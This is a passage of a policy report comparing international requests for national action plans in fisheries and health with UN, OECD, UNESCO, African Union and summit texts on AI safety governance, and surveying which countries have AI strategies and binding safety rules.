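Several governments made substantial changes after receiving a card. South Korea closed loopholes and revised the law on its long-distance fleet before the Commission lifted its yellow card in April 2015, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Analysis Highlights Common Failures in Fight Against Illegal Fishing* (2016). The Solomon Islands doubled its number of fisheries officers after a warning in December 2014, according to IUU Watch, a site run by campaign groups. In all four countries the campaigners studied, large improvements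 in fisheries management had begun within a year. Oceana's *Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022) covers similar evidence from Belize, Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Thailand.

These accounts come from organisations that campaign for the card system, and four case studies without a comparison group can't show how much would have changed anyway. Still, if a government doubles its inspectors soon after a trade warning, and foreign donors didn't pay for the new posts, it probably could have done more earlier, and its apparent lack of capacity may have been partly a matter of priorities.

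Economists have mostly studied the effect of the cards on trade. *Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing* used data from 2004 to 2020 on fish trade between the EU and 26 carded countries, and found that cards had a significant negative impact on the countries that received them. Kim and Lim examined the exports of carded countries in *Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade*, using gravity models, which typically estimate trade from factors such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them. WWF compared imports before and after a card but included only carded countries, so it could not separate the effect of the cards from wider changes in the fish trade.

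A loss of trade would make the threat credible, but it wouldn't show that crews do less illegal fishing, because they may sell to buyers elsewhere. The removal of a card isn't direct evidence of less illegal fishing either. The Pew Charitable Trusts noted in 2016 that the Commission is most likely to lift a card when a government has shown the political will to act promptly. The Commission can also observe new laws and patrols much more easily than hidden catches.

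Ghana and Panama both satisfied the Commission while under pressure and then fell short again, much as states let their shark plans lapse after adopting them. The Commission lifted Ghana's first yellow card in 2015. In 2018 The Pew Charitable Trusts credited the card system with helping to revive the country's small-scale fishery, and passed on reports from fishermen that catches were the best in 25 years. In 2021 the Commission gave Ghana a second card. Panama received its second in 2019, five years after its first was lifted. Unlike with the shark plans, the EU could renew the pressure by issuing another card.

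The system also puts little pressure on governments whose fleets sell mainly at home or to buyers outside the EU. But the threat it poses to others, along with the differences in FAO's questions, may help explain why governments report plans on illegal fishing much more often than plans on seabirds.

Downs and colleagues' best measured example of such pressure is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, states tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which keep oil out of it, and allowed ports to detain or turn away ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance was almost perfect, although the equipment was expensive and reduced cargo space. The new rules made violations expensive and also let port inspectors see whether a ship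 complied.

### Which explanation fits which step?

The best predictor of whether a country adopts a shark plan is whether it catches many sharks. Among countries that do, capacity explains less than one might expect. A plan can be short, and poor countries were slightly more likely than rich ones to have a plan on drug-resistant infections. WHO and its partners surveyed those countries every year, and some had outside help. Regular questions from peers and practical assistance seem able to overcome a lack of resources when countries adopt a plan, although the comparison between fisheries and health is loose.

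Downs and colleagues' argument does not easily explain adoption either. If shallow commitments take so little effort, almost every large shark-catching state should have written a plan by now, but about a third have not. Inertia is a plausible reason, since even a shallow plan takes some work and a busy ministry has little reason to do it if nobody asks about it. Imitation may also have helped plans spread within regions, but no study has separated its effect from the influence of regional bodies.

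The argument about shallow commitments is much better at explaining what the plans contain. More than nine in ten objectives in the shark plans were too vague or open-ended to check, and some of the most complete plans described management that already existed. Missing data and FAO's vague guidance explain only part of this, because a government can set a date for training its port staff without data on sharks or advice from FAO.

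Capacity matters most when governments have to carry out the plans. In 2024 no low-income country reported money for its resistance plan in the national budget, and probably not all of them were merely unwilling. But the reforms that followed the EU's cards, and the poor record of rich states in the fisheries commissions, suggest that willingness matters too. Money and training should help governments that can't act, but unwilling governments need a reason to change their minds. Germany's supply chain law is the clearest sign that domestic campaigners can supply such a reason. The campaigners there could point to a measurable target in the government's own plan.

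Researchers have measured too few effects to test the theories properly at the final step. The best case, the fall in seabird deaths around the Falkland Islands, fits the argument about shallow commitments, because the main measure cost fishers little. No comparable study shows a national plan cutting a profitable shark catch.

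## What have international bodies asked states to do about AI?

No global text yet asks every state to produce a national AI safety framework by a set date, with a review. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has asked its members for national AI strategies, and the UN General Assembly has encouraged governments to develop governance frameworks for safe AI, but neither set a date. The African Union (AU) came closest to FAO's request for national shark plans by setting a timetable with a review, but only for Africa and only for AI strategies in general.

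Five questions help to compare the AI texts with the requests on fisheries and health. Does the text request a national document? Does that document concern safety? Is there a deadline? Does anyone review what states have done? Do governments get help, such as money or advice?

### The OECD and UNESCO

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2024, when it had 47 adherents, including the EU and several countries outside the organisation. Adherents agree to "promote and implement" five principles, one of which covers robustness, security and safety. In the revision, the OECD added to that principle that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

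The OECD says governments "should review and adapt, as appropriate" their rules and ways of assessing AI. A government can do this by amending a few existing laws without writing an AI plan, so the OECD has not really requested a national plan. Its governing Council told one of its committees to write practical guidance, monitor what adherents do and report back within five years, but it set no deadline for governments.

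UNESCO went further in its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 members adopted in November 2021. Members "are encouraged to develop national and regional AI strategies" and "should introduce frameworks for impact assessments" to identify the risks of AI systems and ways to reduce them. Safety and security is one of ten principles, alongside others such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. A government that followed all of this would write part of a safety framework, but a strategy mostly about skills and investment could also comply. The Recommendation sets no deadline for the strategy.

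UNESCO's constitution, a treaty, requires members to put each new recommendation before the competent national authorities within about a year and to report on what they have done. FAO's fisheries questionnaire has no such legal backing. UNESCO asks for a report on its AI recommendation every four years. States therefore have a duty to report on how they have responded to the recommendation, though not to write an AI strategy. Still, a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports, as the early years of the Montreal Protocol showed.

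UNESCO also offers governments readiness assessments. The United States is due to leave the organisation at the end of December 2026 and will then have no duty to report to it.

### The General Assembly and the Global Digital Compact

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, by consensus in March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 100 countries joined as sponsors, according to Report, an Azerbaijani news agency. Its wording is the closest of any global text to a request for national safety frameworks. The Assembly "encourages" states to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

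The resolution lists some of what such a framework might contain, including ways to identify, evaluate, test for and reduce risks before anyone deploys a system. But the Assembly softened the request by asking states to act where appropriate and in line with their national priorities, and by also inviting companies, universities and civil society to contribute in the paragraph on frameworks. "Approaches and frameworks" could mean a statute, a set of principles or a voluntary code, so a government could plausibly claim that it had already complied, much as a fisheries ministry can describe its existing rules in a shark plan.

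The Assembly set no deadline and did not ask governments to report. Its call on states to help developing countries gain access to AI and its benefits was general and came with no fund. A resolution worded precisely enough to measure compliance would have been harder to adopt by consensus, though it is unclear how much harder.

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments replaced the earlier wording "encourages" with "we commit". They committed to promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, making national approaches compatible, and helping poorer countries build capacity. They asked for national documents on other subjects, such as digital skills strategies, but not on AI. Because the AI commitments are general aims, an outsider would struggle to show that any one government had neglected them. The UN General Assembly will review the Compact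 at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The review covers the whole Compact, from internet access to data, and does not require states to present national AI plans.

In late 2024 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed 14 drafts in one day, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft on military AI encouraged states only to "pursue efforts at all levels", without asking for national plans. Another draft was more specific, encouraging states to use national action plans on women, peace and security to better understand how armed violence affects women and girls.

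### The African Union's strategy

In July 2024, the African Union (AU)'s Executive Council, made up of ministers from its member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025 and 2026, governments are meant to write national AI strategies and set up bodies to govern AI, while the AU looks for funding and builds skills. A review follows before the second phase starts in 2028.

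The AU strategy is the only one of these texts that asks for a national document, gives a rough date and includes a review. The date is less strict than the World Health Assembly's deadline for antimicrobial resistance plans, because it marks the end of a phase of work and the AU did not tell each state to have a plan by then. The strategy is also mainly about development. Reducing risks is one of its five main areas of work, and the others are capturing AI's benefits, building capabilities, attracting investment and cooperating. An African government could therefore do what the AU asked and still have no plan for a serious AI incident.

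### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They agreed to build "risk-based policies" in their own countries while recognising that their approaches might differ. Such policies are similar to a national safety framework, but the signatories did not promise to set them out in a single document, meet a deadline or review one another's policies.

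The Bletchley signatories started a scientific review of what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The experts don't check whether the signatories built the policies they had agreed to build.

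At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France about nine months later. Governments set themselves a smaller task with the same deadline. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on proposals for risk thresholds, the points at which the danger from a frontier AI system becomes severe unless someone reduces it. Leaders also supported the creation of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI systems, but none of these commitments included a request for a national plan.

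By the Paris summit in February 2025, safety had become one of several topics. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that also covered access, jobs, competition and energy use. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, almost 90 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration with seven themes, one of them trustworthy AI. They included China and, this time, the United States. The declaration relies on voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for testing AI.

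The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi as the texts moved away from the dangers of frontier AI. This would fit Downs and colleagues' argument that states join agreements that require little of them. But the hosts also invited more countries and chose different subjects, which could also explain the increase.

### The texts compared

| Text | National document? | About safety? | Date for states? | Review? | Help? |
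|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | No; asks governments to adapt their policies | Partly | No | Yes, by an OECD committee | Guidance |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Yes, an AI strategy | Partly | No | Yes, reports every four years | Readiness assessments |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No; signatories to build policies | Yes | No | Of the science only | General promise |
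| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | "Approaches and frameworks" | Yes | No | No | General appeal to states |
| Seoul texts (May 2024) | No | Yes | Only for proposals on thresholds | No | No specific scheme |
| AU strategy (July 2024) | Yes, an AI strategy | Partly | Roughly, by the end of 2026 | Yes, before 2028 | Funds and training planned |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | No | Partly | No | Yes, of the whole Compact | General promise |
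| Paris statement (2025) | No | Partly | No | No | General promise |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | Partly | No | No | Voluntary sharing of tools |

Existing texts thus already contain most of what a global request would need. The General Assembly has provided the subject, UNESCO asks for regular reports and the AU has set a timetable, but nobody has combined the three in a request to all states. The requests with the strongest reviews also cover the broadest subjects, so even if a government reported perfectly to UNESCO, outsiders might learn little about how it would deal with a dangerous frontier system.

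### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, resolution 79/325), contains no request for national plans. The Assembly uses its one paragraph of encouragement to ask states that can afford it to support the two bodies, for instance by paying for delegates from developing countries to travel.

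The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General chose the nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the news agency AP. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to a Russian member. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

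The Assembly wants the Panel's yearly report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". So the Panel can report that countries with a certain kind of national plan handle incidents better, if it finds evidence of this, but it can't tell governments to write one. Its mandate excludes military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, after about three months of work. The Panel (2026) recommends combining binding law with softer instruments such as technical standards and voluntary commitments by developers. It does not call for national safety frameworks in the report's executive summary, governance chapter or list of next steps.

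Several of its findings bear on whether national frameworks would work:

- Policymakers face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can decide now with too little evidence, or wait and perhaps decide too late.
- More than 40 types of governance instrument already exist, but they are fragmented and mostly found in companies. Few of them come with a measure of whether they work in practice. Some have no measure at all, and others count only inputs such as spending or training courses.
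- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.
- The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else.

The lack of expertise is the most serious of these for a request made to all states. A ministry can name a responsible authority and list measures without knowing how to test a frontier model, just as a fisheries ministry can write a shark plan without a biologist on staff, but it would then have trouble carrying out the plan. This comparison is an inference, since the Panel did not study national plans in this way.

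The finding about inputs resembles one on drug resistance, where far more countries offered some training than taught the subject systematically. The Panel warns that governance without effective measurement risks becoming symbolic. It acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well the existing instruments work, and it plans a separate brief on the subject. Until that brief appears, nobody can use the Panel's work to show whether a national AI framework reduces risk.

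### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, puts it at more than 4,200.

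The Dialogue does not negotiate a text. Its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia in 2026, write a summary of what they heard. Even a sentence in favour of national safety frameworks would therefore not have been a request from states to one another. The summary reports four areas of emerging agreement, according to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

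1. AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives should fit together better.

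The four points do not include national frameworks. The second concerns them indirectly, because a country without skilled staff or institutions will find it hard to govern AI even if it has a framework.

The more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the meeting, from governments, companies, researchers and others, give a better idea of what governments want. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments may still consider safety important, since the ranking doesn't show how close the top items were, and a government might see skilled officials as a condition for safety. Both the ranking and the experience with resistance plans suggest that governments would respond better to a request for safety frameworks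 if it came with help.

States also disagreed about the basis for governing AI. EJIL: Talk! compared their statements in Geneva and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. The bloggers also found very little in the statements about a forum for preventing AI from threatening peace and security. They consider universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, the subject most likely to produce commitments.

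Some participants wanted more definite rules. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners asked states to base national AI policies on human rights law. They also wanted the co-chairs' summary to include prohibitions, among them a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports calls in Geneva to move from abstract ethics to implementation. The four areas of agreement contain no prohibitions and no measures with dates.

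*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". That same week the UN launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and technology executives. Its job is to expand access and build trust, and it has no role in regulation.

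The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Unlike their predecessors, they are required by resolution 79/325 to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The results will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. Supporters of national safety frameworks could raise the idea in those consultations, but the resolution does not require the co-chairs to take it up.

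### How the United States, China and Russia have voted

The Assembly agreed on AI more easily in 2024 and 2025 than it did in 2026.

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, proposed by the United States | Consensus |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building, proposed by China | Adopted with 140 countries in support |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue | Consensus |
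| February 2026 | Members of the Panel | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue, in committee | 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions |

The American position has changed the most. After the vote in March 2024, the US ambassador praised the resolution, which her government had written. In August 2025 the United States allowed the new bodies to be approved by consensus. Six months later it voted against appointing the Panel's members, and its representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", as AP reported. She said the United States would work with "like-minded nations" rather than cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

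Later that month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It therefore seems to object more to the UN having authority over AI, and perhaps to texts that ask a lot of states, than to non-binding texts in general. American diplomats might still oppose a non-binding request for national frameworks if a UN body wrote it or reviewed states' responses.

In September 2026 the United States and China disagreed over AI governance in the Security Council. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, the American representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

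China has consistently preferred to work through the UN. Its July 2024 resolution urged countries to help developing states gain access to AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, and China voted for the Panel in 2026. Neither the resolution nor the vote shows whether Beijing would accept an outside review of its own safety framework.

Russia has supported some of the UN's work on AI and resisted some. In September 2024 it tried to add a clause against UN interference in domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, which contains the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment. Russia and North Korea then cast the only two votes against the 2024 draft resolution on military AI in committee, where 165 countries supported it.

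On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru. The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, calls for wider access for developing countries and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. It also includes a clause on respecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, as the newspaper Kommersant reported.

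The draft passed with the votes of 79 of the 178 countries that took part, or 44 percent, because abstentions don't count towards the majority. America's allies in Europe and Asia had voted for the Panel's members only nine months earlier, so they probably objected to the sponsors or to the wording on monopolies and technology-sharing, not to the bodies themselves. The Russian press accounts rely largely on Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, an unreliable source for Western states' reasons, who said they were using tricks to delay important decisions.

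These votes also show why counting supporters can mislead. The Assembly could pass a request for national AI safety frameworks by majority vote, without the United States. Most states would then support the request, but the country with three quarters of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers would not. AI computing power is far more concentrated than shark fishing, where a few countries land most of the world's catch. The response of two governments could therefore matter more for frontier risks than the responses of the other 191 combined. This is an inference from where the computing power is, and it applies less to risks that arise when hospitals, banks and power companies in every country start using AI systems.

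The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026. Press accounts of the draft's 13 points mention no request for national AI safety frameworks.

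## How many states have written AI plans, and what do the plans say about safety?

More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). That is a little over 40 percent of the UN's members. The Bank accepted only standalone, government-led documents with a vision and an action plan for AI, according to TechCentral's *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* (2026). This rule admits strategies that promise only data centres and training courses, and may exclude countries that control AI risks through ordinary laws.

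### Who has an AI strategy

More than half of high-income economies have an AI strategy, but only one of 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, does. Poor countries are slightly more likely than rich ones, however, to have a plan on drug-resistant infections. This may be partly because follow-up is yearly for the resistance plans but only every four years for UNESCO's AI recommendation. Poor countries may also have better uses for their officials' time than writing AI strategies. The Bank recommends spending on electricity, broadband and basic literacy, without which AI tools deliver little.

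A single government decision can change the count of states with AI plans. South Africa published an 86-page draft AI policy in April 2026. Sixteen days later the communications minister withdrew it because officials had found that its references included nonexistent journal articles, most likely invented by an AI tool. The Bank therefore left South Africa off its map. The ministry planned to send a new draft to cabinet in November 2026 and consult the public in January 2027. On that schedule, South Africa, which has Africa's most developed technology sector, will miss the African Union's rough target of the end of 2026 for national strategies.

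The OECD's figures do not count national AI plans. Its database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), listed more than 1,000 AI initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the EU in March 2025, but one country can have dozens of initiatives and no strategy. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that nearly all members have a strategy for using AI in government, and that 30 of 36 have an institution responsible for it. Those strategies cover the state's own use of AI, so they would not normally deal with a dangerous model that a private company releases.

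Digital Action's *New Report* (2026) examined eight Arab countries that were supposed to have AI strategies and ethical frameworks. Morocco had not published the relevant policies, and the researchers could not locate Tunisia's strategy, although the government and the press had both referred to it. In the other six countries (Egypt, Jordan, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), they found plenty of ethical language but weak, voluntary or missing safeguards. Digital Action campaigns on technology and human rights, so it was looking mainly for enforceable rights rather than ways to control frontier AI.

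A broader index covers 135 countries, with data from November 2023 to September 2025. It records evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases where a government had an active framework, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South, according to Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The frameworks range from labour rights to public services, so these figures are only a rough guide to how governments carry out safety measures.

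### The EU's request for strategies by mid-2019

The closest AI parallel to FAO's request is the European Commission's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, published in December 2018, which encouraged every EU member state to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019. Each strategy was to set out how much the country would invest and how it would carry out its measures. A government could include AI in a broader strategy instead of writing a separate one. The request had no legal force and gave governments less than seven months, compared with two years for the shark and resistance plans.

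About ten of the 28 members had published a strategy by the end of June 2019. Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom had published theirs before the Commission asked, so only about five (Czechia, Denmark, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Portugal) published one between the request and the deadline. The number depends a little on what counts as a strategy. Spain, for example, published a research strategy for AI in March 2019 but its full national strategy only in December 2020.

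Most of the other states adopted plans later. In June 2021, the Commission's research centre counted plans in 20 of the 27 remaining members. The latest count is 24 of 27, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, which summarises an OECD review that the Commission paid for. Adoption rose from roughly 36 percent at the deadline to 89 percent. Adoption of the resistance plans rose in almost the same way.

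It is harder to say how much of this was due to the request. Canada, China and Japan had all published AI strategies in 2017, and many European governments would probably have done the same without being asked. EU members are much more likely to have a strategy than high-income economies in general, where the share is somewhere above half, which suggests the request had some effect. But the two counts use different rules, and the high-income group includes many very small economies with less reason to write a strategy.

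The Commission also kept returning to the subject. It revised the plan in 2021, and in May 2026 it described an agreement with the OECD to continue monitoring national strategies and AI investment (European Commission, 2026). Similar repeated follow-up preceded the nearly universal adoption of the resistance plans, although neither case shows what would have happened without it.

Funding is again the weak point, since fewer than half of the EU's members have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. Most pay for AI through general digitalisation programmes or sector budgets. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, also criticised the Commission's role. The auditors found that the EU's investment targets were vague and had not changed since 2018, that it was unclear what each member state should contribute, and that the Commission had no proper system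 for monitoring results.

The precedent has a large limitation for AI safety because the Commission asked mainly for plans to develop and invest in AI. When the EU wanted safety rules, it passed a law that applies directly in every member state.

### What follows a UNESCO readiness assessment?

UNESCO's readiness assessments are supposed to help governments that don't know where to start. A national team examines the country's laws, social conditions, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. It consults officials, companies, academics and civil society, then publishes a country report with recommendations.

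Laos took about a year to complete its assessment, starting in January 2025 and publishing the report on 27 January 2026. The report found uneven access to technology, limited skills and gaps in research capacity. The government said these findings would guide its coming AI strategy, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026). The newspaper also reported that 77 countries were using UNESCO's tools. That figure is not the number of finished assessments, because a country can use the tools for a year before it has a report.

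Chile is a better test of whether policy follows an assessment. It finished one of the first UNESCO assessments in 2023. In 2024 it updated its national AI policy and introduced an AI bill, which has not passed. Two Chilean experts consulted for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) did not expect the bill to advance in its present form, and said that the government that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. One of them said it was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. UNESCO's assessment may have helped to put AI on the government's agenda, but the bill's content seems to have come largely from the EU.

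### What twenty jurisdictions require

Schwab and colleagues looked past the titles of documents and recorded the duties in them. They covered the EU and 19 countries and territories without a frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they searched official gazettes, legal databases and the websites of ministries and regulators for passages on general-purpose AI in four areas:

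- assessing risks that could affect a whole sector or society
- testing models or checking claims about them
- banning certain uses or capabilities
- reporting serious incidents

If a complete search found nothing in one of these areas, the researchers recorded an absence, so that readers could tell a country without a rule from one nobody had examined. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers ended up with 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions.

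Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Almost half are recommendations, and more than half of those are backed only by the authority of the body that published them.

Schwab and colleagues found 136 government provisions on testing and verification, of which 6 were binding. Only two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Basic Act. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty of this kind, which conflicts with its detailed findings on South Korea. Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require an organisation to test its own system.

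Most of these provisions also name a type of test without saying what result would count as failing, a defect they share with the shark plans. Suppose a government tells companies to test chatbots for safety, and one chatbot gives useful instructions for making a nerve agent in 3 of 100 attempts. Nobody could tell from the text of most of the provisions whether it had passed.

Incident reporting is the least developed area. A reporting duty works only if companies know whom to tell, which events to report, how soon, and what happens if they don't. Eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 27 provisions that exist elsewhere, only three set both a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Two are in EU law, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report harm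 from generative AI they use. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

Several countries route AI incidents through channels they built for other problems, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. This saves them from creating a new system, and the regulator already knows the companies. But even a serious AI incident may not trigger a report if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious payment.

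Nearly every country has a body responsible for AI. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 such bodies, but governments had created only 31 of them specifically for AI. Four of those 31 have enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI systems, and of these, only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

These results describe written texts, and practice can be stricter or laxer. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". Japan has no binding law in the dataset, but its guidance may change behaviour more than an unenforced statute would. Guidance from financial regulators can have a similar effect, because banks expect their supervisors to ask about it at the next inspection.

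The comparison also favours the EU somewhat, because Schwab and colleagues took some of their definitions from the AI Act. They chose the 20 jurisdictions for their variety and influence in AI policy, so the percentages don't apply to the whole world. Countries with little or no AI policy are probably underrepresented.

### How to grade a country's AI policy

A strict law may leave the details for later, while a voluntary guide may explain exactly how to test a model. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a method that keeps legal force and detail apart:

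1. The evaluator lists every official document that a government had adopted by a fixed date, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets.
2. The evaluator answers a set of detailed questions under 25 criteria, which include testing and auditing, human oversight, institutional capacity and enforceability.
3. Each answer gets a score from 1, for no relevant provision, to 5, for a detailed one that names who does what. The evaluator must cite the passage that supports the score.
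4. If the search can't settle whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks the question as not scorable instead of giving it a 1.
5. The scores are averages at each level, first within a criterion, then within one of five categories, and finally across the categories.

Safety is one of the five categories and counts for a fifth of the total by default. It contains five criteria, so the one covering testing and auditing makes up 4 percent of the total. A country with no safety provisions can still get a respectable total, since a score of 1 on safety and 4 in each of the other categories gives 3.4 overall. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the category scores before the total.

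Full scores have not been published for any country. In the one example given, which covers only legal force, the EU and South Korea would score 5 for their AI laws, and Singapore would score 2 for its main governance framework, which is official but voluntary. Singapore might do better on other questions, since it offers companies a practical testing toolkit and published a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026.

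Like Schwab and colleagues, they assess documents rather than results, so a country with a high score might still never inspect a company. The method also still needs its most important test, in which several people grade the same country independently and compare their answers.

### Where leading developers work, or rules came first

Most frontier models come from the United States and China, which Schwab and colleagues left out of their sample. The EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea host few or no frontier developers but acted early. None of the five relies on a single national plan of the kind FAO requested.

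| | Main documents | Binding on developers of large models? | Who can enforce the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024) | Yes | The Commission's AI Office |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) and rules for AI services | The framework is not; the service rules are | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration |
| United States | State laws and a White House accord (2026) | State laws are; the accord is not | Mainly state attorneys general |
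| United Kingdom | Five principles for existing regulators | No general duty | Regulators, within their own fields |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Yes | The science ministry |

#### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to a complete safety framework. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice contains more detailed instructions.

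No international request seems to have prompted the law. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation and almost three years before the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. However, EU negotiators did align the Act's definition of an AI system with the OECD's non-binding one. A fisheries treaty similarly took its definition of illegal fishing from a voluntary plan.

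#### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is, by title, almost exactly a national AI safety framework. A national standards committee published it in September 2024 and a second version a year later. It classifies AI risks, including loss of control, and recommends measures against them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents it as part of China's contribution to global governance. The conference is based in China and Chinese researchers wrote most of the report, so this is close to an official view.

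The framework is guidance, and companies' legal duties come from other rules. Chinese rules from 2022 and 2023 require providers of certain public AI services to undergo security assessments and control what their systems produce. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label synthetic content. China had no general AI law as of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues.

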